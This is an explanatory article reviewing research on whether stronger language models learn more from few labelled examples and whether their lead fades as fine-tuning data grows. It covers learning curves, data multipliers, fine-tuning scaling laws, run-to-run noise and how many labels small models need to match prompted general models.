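# Do stronger language models generalise better from few examples, and does the advantage vanish as data grows?

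## What does it mean to generalise better from few examples?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next fragment of a text, given the text so far. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of building one, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its *parameters*, or *weights*) to improve its predictions on an enormous body of general text. The pretrained model can translate, summarise and answer questions, but often not well enough for a particular job. For that job, people collect *labelled data*, examples that pair an input with the right answer, such as a bank customer's message with the intent behind it.

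Models are usually taught from such examples in one of two ways. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on the examples, which changes its weights. *In-context learning* puts them in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, and leaves the weights unchanged. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes in-context learning as an efficient way to activate knowledge the model already has from pretraining. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A *zero-shot* test gives the model only an instruction, a *one-shot* test adds one worked example, and a *few-shot* test adds as many as the prompt can hold, which for GPT-3 was typically 10 to 100. Outside prompting, "few" has a less fixed meaning. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited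 Labelled Data*, put the usual range at 0 to 50 labelled examples per class, where a class is one of the possible answers.

To generalise is to do well on cases that were not among the examples. Researchers therefore hold some labelled cases back and score the model on those. *Accuracy* is the share of held-out cases it gets right. *Loss* is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer, so lower is better, and it registers improvements too small to turn a wrong answer into a right one. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, scored their small models by loss partly for this reason: accuracy on practical tasks was still no better than chance at that scale. Some loss remains however much data anyone adds, for instance because some labels are wrong. This part is the *irreducible loss*, and whatever lies above it is *reducible*.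 (For pretraining, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) splits the loss into three parts: a floor that no amount of scaling removes, a part due to the model's limited size and a part due to the shortage of data.)

A stronger model generalises better from few examples if it does better on unseen cases than a weaker model given the same examples (say, 50). Its lead may not shrink as examples are added. It could be ten points ahead at 50 examples and still ten points ahead at 5,000. An early lead also doesn't prove that the stronger model learns faster, since it may have known more of the task beforehand. *The Prompt Report* (2024) points out that the GPT-3 paper deliberately left open whether examples in a prompt teach anything new.

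### What "stronger" can mean

One model may be stronger than another because it has more parameters, because it had more or better pretraining, or because it belongs to a later generation. Later generations usually differ in size and pretraining as well as in training methods. Suppose a frontier model from 2026 needs a tenth as many labels as a small model from 2019 to perform equally well. That result is useful to anyone choosing between the two, but it does not show whether the improvement came from size, pretraining or better training methods, because all three changed at once.

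Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of pretraining in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* by comparing the losses of models of equal size. They trained some on Python code from scratch, and pretrained others on ordinary text before fine-tuning them on the same code. Any difference in loss therefore comes from pretraining and not from size.

The effect of model size is hard to isolate because many small models now learn from the output of large ones, a practice known as distillation. A distilled small model and a large one therefore differ in more than parameter count, since the small model has learned partly from the large one. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a carefully tuned model with 300 million parameters, trained on 200 million tokens (word fragments) of text, reached a loss of 3.57. Averaging the predictions of eight such models lowered the loss to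 3.32. The researchers then generated text from the group and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mix of that text and the real text. The new model reached 3.36, which kept 83% of the group's improvement with the same size and the same real data as the first model.

### Three readings of one advantage

A *learning curve* plots performance on unseen cases against the number of training examples. At least three measures describe how far apart the curves of a weaker and a stronger model are. The *performance gap* is the vertical distance between them, which is the difference in loss or accuracy at a given number of examples. The ratio of reducible losses is the weaker model's reducible loss divided by the stronger model's. The *data multiplier* compares the curves horizontally, as how many times as many examples the weaker model needs to match the stronger one.

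These can give very different results. For example, two models could have the same irreducible loss, but a reducible loss after D examples of 2/√D for the weaker model and 1/√D for the stronger.

| Examples (D) | Weaker model | Stronger model | Performance gap | Ratio | Examples the weaker model needs to match | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2 | 400 | 4 |
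| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 2 | 40,000 | 4 |

Suppose a weaker model's error is 2/√D and a stronger model's is 1/√D, where D is the number of labelled examples. Setting 2/√D′ equal to 1/√D gives D′ = 4D, so the weaker model always needs four times as much data to match the stronger one. As D grows from 100 to 10,000, the gap in error shrinks tenfold, and anyone who looks only at the gap will report that the advantage is vanishing. Over the same range, the number of labels saved grows from 300 to 30,000. All three measures are valid, but the gap should matter most to users affected by the model's errors, and the fourfold multiplier to whoever pays the annotators.

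*Pre-training under infinite compute* gives the general rule. If both curves have the form A/D^α + E, with the same exponent α and floor E, the multiplier is constant and equals the ratio of the two values of A raised to the power 1/α. In the example that is 2 squared, or 4. When the exponent is small, a small difference in loss can correspond to a very large difference in data. The fitted curves in that paper, which describe pretraining recipes and not models of different strength, had exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. With exponents that small, a twofold ratio of reducible losses would mean a multiplier of about 19.

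The formulas for real curves are unknown, so the multiplier has to be estimated. In Kotha and Liang's procedure, they train with a reference method on several amounts of data (4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 million tokens) and fit a curve through the losses. For any other method, they use the curve to find how much data the reference would have needed to reach the same loss. The ratio of two such figures is the data-efficiency improvement of one method over another. They use this procedure because they think comparing losses directly gives a misleading impression of how large an improvement is. It also works for comparing two models, provided the weaker model's curve reaches the stronger model's loss within the measured range. Otherwise, the multiplier depends on extrapolation or is undefined.

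An advantage measured horizontally does not always last. Hernandez and colleagues measured the multiplier for pretrained models over models of equal size without pretraining, and it fell as data grew. For a model of 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining had about the same effect as multiplying the fine-tuning data by 1,000. By their fitted law, each tenfold increase in fine-tuning data cuts the multiplier by a factor of about 6.6, at least while data remains scarce. In this case the lead shrinks on both axes, which is much better evidence of a vanishing advantage than a narrowing gap alone.

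Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, found the same disagreement between measures in practice. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large in two ways, with a task description written into the input or with a generic classifier on top. To compare the two learning curves, they measured the area between them over the range of accuracies that both reached, then divided it by the height of that range. This gives the average number of examples the description saved. It saved about 3,500 examples on MNLI, a large dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and about 280 on RTE, a small dataset of the same kind. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the model with the description needed 424 more examples on average. They note that on the large datasets the saving in examples persisted, although the gain in performance was smaller.

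The ratio of reducible losses depends on the irreducible loss, which has to be estimated because nobody can observe it directly. Suppose the irreducible loss in the worked example is 0.50. At 10,000 examples the total losses are 0.52 and 0.51. Their ratio is 1.02, which makes the models look almost equal, but subtracting the irreducible loss from each first gives a ratio of 2. An analyst who estimates the irreducible loss at 0.49 will instead get 1.5 and wrongly conclude that the advantage is shrinking. This error grows as the total losses approach the irreducible loss, which is where people most want to know whether the advantage has vanished. Accuracy has a related problem, because two good models can both score close to its maximum.

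### The area under the curve

A whole learning curve can also be summarised as one number. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (December 2025) rescale each task's curve so that 0 is the model's zero-shot accuracy and 1 is the best attainable accuracy, which they take to be human-level accuracy or the best score they saw after fine-tuning, whichever is higher. Their measure of data efficiency is the area under this rescaled curve from no examples to 5,000, with the number of examples on a logarithmic scale. An area near 1 means that a handful of examples brings nearly all the attainable improvement, while an area near 0 means that improvement comes only after many examples.

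Je and Raffel fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on 30 tasks in fields such as law, medicine, finance and logic puzzles. They used 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 examples. The areas under the learning curves ranged from 0.165 for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, to 0.770 for a puzzle about sequences of events. Under the simple power curve they use as an approximation, 50 examples would bring about 79% of the attainable improvement on the puzzle and about 2% on BoolQ.

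Performance on most tasks levelled off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples. In the original runs, the median accuracy across tasks was 0.67 with 50 examples, 0.872 with 1,000, 0.923 with 2,500 and 0.937 with 5,000. Some of this flattening may come from the set-up, because training stopped after at most 500 steps of 32 examples each. That allows hundreds of passes through a set of 50 but only about three through a set of 5,000. Je and Raffel found only marginal gains with budgets of up to 10,000 examples, but judging by their description, the same cap applied. One exception was MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects, where the model stayed below about 75% of human performance even with 10,000 examples.

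Je and Raffel found only a weak rank correlation (−0.31) between zero-shot accuracy on a task and data efficiency, and higher accuracy went, if anything, with lower efficiency. Llama started at 25% on MMLU, counting objects and the sequence puzzle, and the areas measuring its data efficiency were 0.382, 0.523 and 0.770. It started at 85% on BoolQ and 82% on a task about court opinions that overrule earlier decisions, and the areas were 0.165 and 0.516. A better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.675, was how similar in direction the weight updates were for the examples the model was least sure of. Je and Raffel could estimate this from 32 labelled examples.

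Their measure ranks tasks for a given model, but it would be a poor way to rank models, because the rescaling sets every model's zero-shot accuracy to zero and so erases any head start. For example, a stronger model might start at 80% and a weaker one at 40%, with both ending at 90%. With 50 examples, the stronger model might reach 82% and the weaker 65%. The stronger model would then be 17 points ahead, but it would have made only a fifth of its total improvement while the weaker had made half, so the weaker model would get the larger area. Whether that counts as "better learning" is debatable, and it is a separate question from which model to use when there are only 50 labels.

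### Why small comparisons are noisy

A learning curve is an estimate, and it is least reliable when there are few examples. Fifty examples picked at random may miss a whole kind of case that another fifty would include. When Je and Raffel repeated their runs with two further random draws, the median difference in accuracy from the original runs was about 2.8 points at 50 examples and about 1 point at 5,000. Even the order of examples in a prompt matters. Pecher and colleagues, who reviewed 415 papers on these effects, cite cases where reordering the same examples reduced a model's performance from state-of-the-art to random guessing.

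Fine-tuning adds another source of chance, the *random seed*, a number that determines, among other things, the order in which training visits the examples. In the few-shot experiments of *MEAL* (2022), runs that shared a training set and differed only in the seed scored up to 23.5 points apart. Failed and successful runs alike fitted their training examples almost perfectly, so a researcher could not identify the failures from the training loss. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance in accuracy over five seeds of 18.22 on the small RTE dataset and 0.07 on QQP, a collection of paired questions. The RTE figure corresponds to a standard deviation of a little over four points. If two models both vary that much, and a researcher averages five runs of each, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so a five-point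 lead could still be due to chance.

The four points of noise may affect the larger model more than the smaller one, which would make comparing them even less reliable. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) describes the instability as especially bad for the large version of BERT, an early language model from Google, on small datasets, where pretraining should help most. A single unlucky run can therefore hide a real advantage of the larger model.

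Picking the best of many runs can make a model seem to generalise better than it typically does. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), the best BERT model from a large set of runs scored far above the expected score of a single run, especially on the smaller datasets. On some datasets, reruns alone made BERT competitive with newer models that had better pretraining. Picking the best of many prompts inflates scores in the same way. A model that guesses at random on 100 yes-or-no questions will average 50%, but the best of ten such attempts will average nearly 58%. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) corrects for this by comparing the best prompt's score with the best of an equal number of random guessers. It tests OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On two of the four datasets shown, the model's best prompt beat the average score for random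 guessing but did not beat this stronger baseline.

Poor tuning can also be mistaken for a lack of data. Tuning means choosing settings such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the number of training steps. The experiments in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) cut three datasets to 1,000 examples and trained BERT with 25 seeds on each. Many more runs failed than on the full data, but training for as many steps as on the full dataset removed nearly all the extra instability. The smaller datasets had caused it mainly by shortening the training runs. Kotha and Liang lowered the learning rate over only the last tenth of training instead of throughout, and on mathematical text this change alone helped as much as having 28 times the data. Few of the differences people want to measure between models are that large, so a comparison between a carefully tuned model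 and one with default settings is weak evidence about the models themselves.

Many few-shot results rely on more labelled examples than the few used to teach the model. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, observed that earlier work chose prompts and settings using large validation sets, often many times the size of the training set. They tested nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on factual questions with only five examples both to teach the model and to choose the prompt, for instance by holding out each example in turn and using the other four. Prompts chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt, and a smaller model whose prompt was chosen on held-out data often beat a larger one whose prompt was not. The worst failures were more severe with the largest model, where about one time in twenty the chosen prompt did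 around 40% worse than an average prompt.

Fine-tuning did no better in tests by Perez and colleagues. ADAPET, then a leading few-shot method, lost 2 to 10% across eight tasks when they chose its settings from 32 training examples, and its average fell below those of two earlier methods that it had seemed to surpass. Je and Raffel guard against this problem by capping the validation set at a fifth of the training set, so a model trained on 50 examples has at most 10 for deciding when to stop. The cap reflects what a small project would have, but it also adds noise, because one example in ten changes validation accuracy by ten points.

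Perez and colleagues propose counting every labelled example that influenced any decision as data, whether it was used to adjust weights, pick a prompt or choose a stopping point. If researchers report a result as using 32 examples but selected the prompt on 500 validation cases, the result should be plotted at 532 on the horizontal axis.

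## How do stronger and weaker models compare when fine-tuned on the same data?

The cleanest way to compare models is to fine-tune ones that differ only in size on increasingly large training sets and plot a learning curve for each. *Performance-Efficiency Trade-Offs in Adapting Language Models to Text Classification Tasks* (Aina, Voskarides and Blanco, 2022) reports this comparison for five versions of BERT, which had 11 million to 335 million parameters and the same pretraining text. The training sets doubled repeatedly from 20 examples to 20,480. The tasks were to sort news articles and questions by topic and to judge how favourable a review was.

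The accuracy gap between the largest version and the smaller ones always shrank as the training set grew. With 20,480 examples, even the smallest version came within five points of the best accuracy on at least three of the four datasets. With fewer examples, it got that close only with distillation from the largest version.

On reviews with one to five stars, however, the largest version did worse than the 41-million-parameter version when both had fewer than 160 examples. Aina and colleagues suggest that a small model may depend less on its random starting point because it has fewer weights to adjust. This fits the instability other researchers saw when they fine-tuned the large BERT on small datasets. With fewer than 320 examples, training BERT to fill in a missing word after the review (for instance "great" or "terrible") worked better than training a new classifier on top of it, so a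 large model's poor results from few examples can be due to the training method.

### From thousands of examples to millions

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, ran a much larger version of this comparison at Google. They pretrained two sets of models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters, one on English and German text and the other on English and Chinese. Within a set, the models differed only in size. They fine-tuned the models to translate from English into German (up to 4.5 million examples) or Chinese (up to 25 million), and to summarise news articles in four languages (up to 900,000). To reduce noise, they averaged each result over three runs on different random subsets of the data.

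They compared three methods. *Full tuning* adjusts every weight in the model. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) freezes the pretrained weights and trains pairs of small matrices whose product is added to them, which added 0.19% more parameters to the 1-billion-parameter model. *Prompt tuning* also freezes the model and trains only a short sequence of vectors placed before every input, which added 0.017%.

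For all three, Zhang and colleagues fitted the law

loss = A · X^(−α) · D^(−β) + E

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and X is the model's size, or the amount of pretraining text in the experiments that varied that instead. E is the irreducible loss and A is a constant. The exponents α and β give the speed at which the reducible loss falls as X and D grow.

| Task | Method | α for model size | α for pretraining data | β for fine-tuning data | E |
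|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | Full tuning | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| English–German | LoRA | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.081 | 0.62 |
| English–German | Prompt tuning | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.051 | 0.62 |
| English–Chinese | Full tuning | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| English–Chinese | LoRA | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.025 | 0.73 |
| English–Chinese | Prompt tuning | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.77 |
| Summarisation | Full tuning | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.087 | 0.98 |
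| Summarisation | LoRA | 0.11 | 0.073 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Summarisation | Prompt tuning | 0.10 | 0.069 | 0.025 | 0.0005 |

In every row, model size has the largest exponent. With full tuning on English–German translation, doubling the model's size cuts the reducible loss by about 30%, while doubling the fine-tuning data cuts it by about 10%. For summarisation, the figures are 15% and 6%. By these exponents, a model of half the size would need about 11 times as much data to match the larger model on English–German, 5 times on English–Chinese and 7 times on summarisation. The same calculation for LoRA on English–Chinese gives a multiplier of more than 5,000, but only because doubling the data cuts the reducible loss by less than 2%.

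Pretraining data mattered less than model size, but this result is less certain. Zhang and colleagues used copies of the 1-billion-parameter model saved partway through its pretraining, which they acknowledge are an imperfect substitute for separate models pretrained on less text.

Whether the advantage vanishes depends on the form of the law. The law above multiplies the terms for model size and data, so the gap between two models shrinks as data grows. Zhang and colleagues also tried a law that adds the two terms, A/X^α + B/D^β + E, under which the gap would stay the same at any amount of data. The two laws fit almost equally well. On points left out of the fitting, the multiplicative law had an average error of 0.0048 for English–German, against 0.0079 for the additive law, and 0.018 against 0.022 for English–Chinese. On summarisation the additive law did slightly better, with 0.013 against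 0.014. Later work has nonetheless built on the multiplicative form. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, absorbs model size into a single constant that multiplies the data term.

The law also failed in some cases when Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and used it to predict the 16-billion model's results. The largest errors were for LoRA and prompt tuning on English–Chinese. They attribute the failures to having only four model sizes to fit and to an unstable pretraining run that left the 16-billion English–Chinese model weaker than its size would suggest. Comparisons that treat parameter count as a measure of strength can therefore be misleading.

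I would not lean hard on the individual exponents either.

The irreducible loss, E, should depend mostly on the task, but its fitted value for summarisation ranges from 0.98 with full tuning to almost zero with prompt tuning. When a curve is nearly flat, many combinations of E and the exponent fit it about equally well, and lower values of E go with smaller exponents. LoRA and prompt tuning also used 8,000 to 100,000 examples, while full tuning used 100,000 or more, so the higher β for full tuning may partly reflect the range of data rather than the method. The steepest exponent for model size, 0.52, comes from the one setting where loss poorly predicted translation quality. As model size varied, the correlation between loss and a standard measure of translation quality was only −0.18 in that setting, compared with −0.89 to −0.99 in the other eight.

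Even the smallest training set here, 8,000 examples, is far more than most people would call "few".

### Sixteen examples and unfamiliar cases

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, fine-tuned seven models from OPT, an open family from Meta. The models ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters and were all pretrained on the same data. The training sets had only 16 to 128 examples, with ten different sets of each size. In two of the tasks, MNLI and RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

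They then tested the models on HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs designed to share most of their words whether or not one sentence follows from the other. A model that has only learned to look for shared words therefore does badly. After fine-tuning on 16 RTE examples, the 2.7-billion model scored on average about 3 points higher on HANS than the 125-million model. The 6.7-billion model was 12 points higher, the 13-billion model 14 and the 30-billion model 9. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the gains were similar, at 1, 10, 11 and 7 points. Size helped a good deal, but most of the improvement came between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, and the 30-billion model scored lower than the 6.7-billion and 13-billion models.

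As the training sets grew to 128 examples, the larger models improved on HANS, which tests unfamiliar cases. The smallest model improved on ordinary test cases but stayed poor on HANS. The larger models' lead on unfamiliar cases therefore grew with more data, at least over this short range, and an ordinary test set would not have shown this.

Some of the smaller models' weakness came from when training was stopped. Only the largest models did well on HANS when Mosbach and colleagues chose the stopping point by accuracy on ordinary cases. When they chose it by accuracy on HANS itself, seven of the ten runs of the 2.7-billion-parameter model did at least as well there as on ordinary cases. Somebody with only 16 labelled examples could not do this, because it takes extra labelled examples of the unfamiliar kind. On a third task, spotting duplicate questions, model size made no clear difference,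 and only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the more common answer.

### Newer open models

The most recent of these comparisons comes from Baseten, a company that fine-tunes models for customers. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned nine models on four customers' tasks. The models came from two open families, Alibaba's Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion).

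With 5,000 examples per task, loss fell steadily as models grew. The fitted exponents for model size were 0.31 to 0.40 with LoRA and 0.40 to 0.51 with full fine-tuning, close to those Zhang and colleagues found for translation. The agreement is encouraging but loose, since each fit uses six model sizes. One exponent dropped from 0.51 to 0.33 when O'Neill and colleagues replaced their default learning rate with the best one for each model.

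To test whether model size changes the value of extra data, one experiment used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 examples of two tasks. Tripling the data lowered the loss by nearly the same percentage for all three models, about 20% on one task and 8% on the other. The absolute gap between their losses therefore narrowed slightly, while the ratio stayed nearly constant. This roughly matches the multiplicative law when the irreducible loss is small. Under the additive law, every model's loss would fall by the same amount, which would be a larger percentage for the stronger models.

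The test is limited because the largest model was only 3.5 times the size of the smallest and the data only tripled. It also started at 5,000 examples, by which point many of the learning curves Je and Raffel measured had flattened. The labels were unusually clean because a model drafted each answer and revised it until it passed the customer's evaluation. Noisier labels would raise the irreducible loss, and the percentages might then differ between models.

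In the Google experiments, Zhang and colleagues chose the learning rate on the 1-billion-parameter model and used it for all the others, which would have put larger models at a disadvantage if they needed a different rate. The Baseten experiments by O'Neill and colleagues make this less likely. The best learning rate for LoRA was the same from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and for full tuning any change with size was too small to establish.

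For newer models, the total number of parameters can be a misleading measure of size, because *mixture-of-experts* models use only some of their parameters for each token. The version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters uses 3.3 billion per token, and after fine-tuning it reached about the same loss as an ordinary model with 8.5 billion. Comparing models from different families by their loss is also risky, because the model with the lower loss sometimes gave answers that scored worse in the customers' evaluations.

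### One generation against another

*OpenDataArena* (2025), a project of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, compares different generations of models of similar size. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B on more than 120 public datasets with fixed settings, and scored them on 22 benchmarks. Qwen3, the newest, had the highest median score in every field. Qwen2.5 generally came second and Llama last.

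After fine-tuning on AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a large dataset of worked solutions, Qwen2.5 gained 37.7 points in mathematics to reach 77.4, while Llama gained 58.5 to reach 74.5. Subtracting these gains shows that Qwen2.5's lead fell from almost 24 points to 3. In programming, its lead fell from 21 points to 5. These results are among the clearest signs that plenty of good data can make up for weaker pretraining. However, each model has only two measurements, one before and one after fine-tuning, which is too few to trace a learning curve. Llama's starting score may also have been low partly because its answers were in the wrong format.

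However, weaker models do not always gain more. Qwen3 had the highest final scores and also made large gains. In mathematics, the datasets that worked best for Qwen2.5 generally worked best for Qwen3 too (a rank correlation of 0.90), but this was not true for general instruction-following (−0.32). The team suspects that Qwen3 had already learned what it could learn from the general datasets.

Comparisons of OpenAI's models are smaller. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Automated Feedback Systems for Tutor Training in Low-Resource Scenarios*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4o to highlight praise in tutors' messages, using 13 to 520 examples. GPT-4o's lead grew until about 130 examples and had almost disappeared by 520. This is weak evidence that the advantage vanishes as data grows, because the test set had only 65 messages and only 13 of the training examples were real. The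 rest were variations on those 13 that GPT-4o had helped to write, so GPT-3.5 was trained partly on GPT-4o's output, and the larger training sets added little new information for either model.

*AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) compares GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini, the full GPT-4.1 and two Mistral models, fine-tuned on up to 2,000 examples. Once the training set was large enough, the mid-sized and large models performed almost equally well. Performance did not rise steadily with more examples, however. In one set of results, the full GPT-4.1 did worse after fine-tuning on 500 examples than with no fine-tuning, and the Mistral models improved on their original versions only at 2,000.

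*Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry* (Jablonka et al., 2024) makes a different kind of comparison, between a language model and specialised methods. GPT-3, fine-tuned to answer questions about molecules, materials and reactions, matched or beat conventional machine learning, especially when data was scarce. The review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* describes one case, about how metals mix in alloys, in which GPT-3 needed fewer examples than the specialised models to reach comparable accuracy.

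A fine-tuned language model can also do worse than specialised models when training data is scarce. The research notes *GPT-3 as a Molecular Property Classifier* describe a study in which GPT-3 classified molecules by their electronic properties. With fewer than 1,000 training examples, its accuracy stayed below 60%, and networks that took the molecule's structure as input did better. GPT-3 received the molecules as strings of text and needed about 9,600 of them to pass 90%. On a separate dataset of 572 molecules, it was slightly ahead (88% against 86%). The competing models in these studies are not weaker language models, so the results are better evidence of how much general pretraining helps on a given task than of whether a stronger language model learns faster than a weaker one.

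### Are a few hundred examples enough?

Some researchers have argued that a strong pretrained model needs very little fine-tuning data if the examples are good. They reason that pretraining has already supplied the knowledge and skills, so a few examples are enough to show the model how to use them. The best-known cases are LIMA (2023), a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers for training a general assistant, and LIMO (2025), a set of about 800 worked solutions to mathematics problems.

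The OpenDataArena results partly support this. LIMA and LIMO were among the most efficient datasets per example, but they often trailed larger, well-made datasets in final performance, and LIMO lowered Llama 3.1's mathematics score. The team concludes that a strong model may generalise from a handful of examples where a weaker one needs more data to learn reliably.

That conclusion fits the idea that stronger models have their biggest advantage when there are few examples, but the evidence is limited. It rests largely on how one model responded to one dataset. The datasets differed in content as well as size, and nobody trained the models on increasingly large subsets of a single dataset. The training settings were also fixed, and settings that suit 100,000 examples may not suit 800. The original LIMA and LIMO results came from models with 65 and 32 billion parameters, several times larger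 than the ones tested here.

The efficiency measure divides the improvement in score by the number of examples, which strongly favours small datasets. If 800 examples raise a score by one point, 100,000 examples would have to raise it by 125 points to count as equally efficient, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. The final score is a better measure for someone who wants the best final model, and models fine-tuned on the larger datasets usually scored higher.

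### Why the newest models are missing

None of these comparisons includes a frontier model from 2026. The leading companies keep the weights of their best models private, so outsiders can fine-tune those models only if the companies offer fine-tuning as a service. OpenAI is withdrawing its service. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model before, and from 6 January 2027 its remaining customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs. Even before that, the GPT-5 family was missing from the public list of models available for fine-tuning, according to an April reply in *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

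Some of the older comparisons will soon be impossible to repeat, because OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with customers' fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027.

Open models avoid these restrictions, but a model family does not always include the sizes needed for a comparison within it. O'Neill and colleagues chose Qwen3 over newer Qwen releases because the newer ones do not offer the same range of ordinary models from small to large.

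## How many labels does a small model need to match a frontier model?

Most people who want to classify text can either fine-tune a small model on whatever labels they can afford or prompt a large general model with a handful of examples or none, so they aren't comparing two models trained on the same data. The *break-even point* is the number of labelled examples at which the fine-tuned small model matches the prompted large one.

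On a graph of score against number of labels, a general model given no examples is a horizontal line, because its score does not depend on the labels. The small model's learning curve starts below the line and usually crosses it as labels are added. The crossing is hard to locate because each score on the curve is an average of several noisy runs. If the curve is nearly flat where it meets the line, an error of one point in the score can move the crossing by thousands of labels.

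Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, train a small model on fixed budgets of 100 labels and up, with five random subsets at each budget. They subtract the general model's score from the small model's on the same test cases, then resample the runs and test cases 10,000 times to get a 95% interval for the difference. The break-even point is the smallest budget at which the whole interval lies above zero. If 100 labels fail this test and 250 pass, they report the break-even point as "100–250".

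### A hundred labels, or three hundred

Pecher and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, measured how many labels small fine-tuned models needed to match general models on eight English datasets, four with two classes and four with 4 to 14. They fine-tuned the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa and compared them with Flan-T5, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B and GPT-4o mini. None of these six general models was a frontier model when the results came out. The training sets ranged from one label per class to the full dataset. They repeated fine-tuning 100 times and the other methods 10 to 20 times.

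Their score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A class's F1 is high only if the model finds most of the cases in that class and most of the cases it assigns to the class belong there.

The small models needed about 100 labels on average to draw level. Allowing for the variation between runs raised that by 100 to 200%, so a cautious user should plan for 200 to 300. The increase depended heavily on how people used the general model:

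- Zero-shot prompting varied least between runs, and the largest increase was 1,750 labels, on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ.
- With examples in the prompt, the increase reached 11,000 labels on SST2, a set of film-review sentences. On SNIPS, which has seven voice-assistant requests, 50 labels were enough on average, but all 15,000 were not enough once variation counted.
- Against general models that had themselves been fine-tuned on the labels, the break-even point rose by up to 500%, on the topic dataset DBpedia.

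A general model with a lucky draw of examples in its prompt can stay competitive however many labels the small model gets.

RoBERTa, which is slightly larger than BERT and had far more pretraining, did worse than BERT with fewer than 20 to 100 labels. It did better with more labels, and needed fewer labels than BERT to break even.

Two choices in the set-up could bias the label count in opposite directions. Training stopped after at most ten passes, which is 250 steps for 100 labels in batches of four. Short runs are a known cause of failed fine-tuning, so the small models might have needed fewer labels with longer training. Every general model also received a prompt tuned for Mistral 7B, which may have lowered the other models' scores and so reduced the number of labels needed to match them.

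Tens of labels may be enough for some tasks. In *Improving text classification*, Buckmann and Hill (2025) fitted a logistic regression to the internal representations of a small language model. They tested it on 17 tasks with two to four classes and describe the result as a strong "tens-of-shot" classifier. Even someone who uses a general model without examples needs some labels to check that it works.

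### Do many classes help?

Pecher and colleagues found that tasks with only two answers needed far more labels than tasks with more classes, probably because of what they tested. Three of the four two-answer tasks tested whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two sentences mean the same thing, and what a passage implies, which all depend on general knowledge of language from pretraining. The tasks with more classes sorted texts by topic or type of request, which a few words are often enough to identify. One of the prompted models, Flan-T5, also had trouble with long lists of options. With examples in its prompt, it put every DBpedia text in the same class, but it stopped doing so when there were fewer classes.

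*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) reports learning curves for XLM-RoBERTa, a small multilingual model, fine-tuned to find personal information. With 100 examples, the model scored 0.888 when it only had to mark the information, but 0.360 when it also had to choose among 17 types, so having more classes does not in itself make a task easier to learn. On the marking task alone, it overtook OpenAI's ready-made filter at about 100 examples in three languages other than English, 500 on synthetic English text and 1,000 on synthetic medical text.

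Iqbal and colleagues report the reverse of Pecher's ranking. Their general model is Jev, a commercial *typed decision model* released in September 2026, which needs no training and returns a probability for each answer on a list. DeBERTa-v3-large, a small model of the same type as BERT, overtook Jev with 100–250 labels on HateXplain, which has three classes of post. It needed 2,500–5,000 labels on HWU64, which has 64 kinds of request to a home assistant. It never clearly overtook Jev on CLINC150, which has 150 kinds of request, even with all 14,939 labels.

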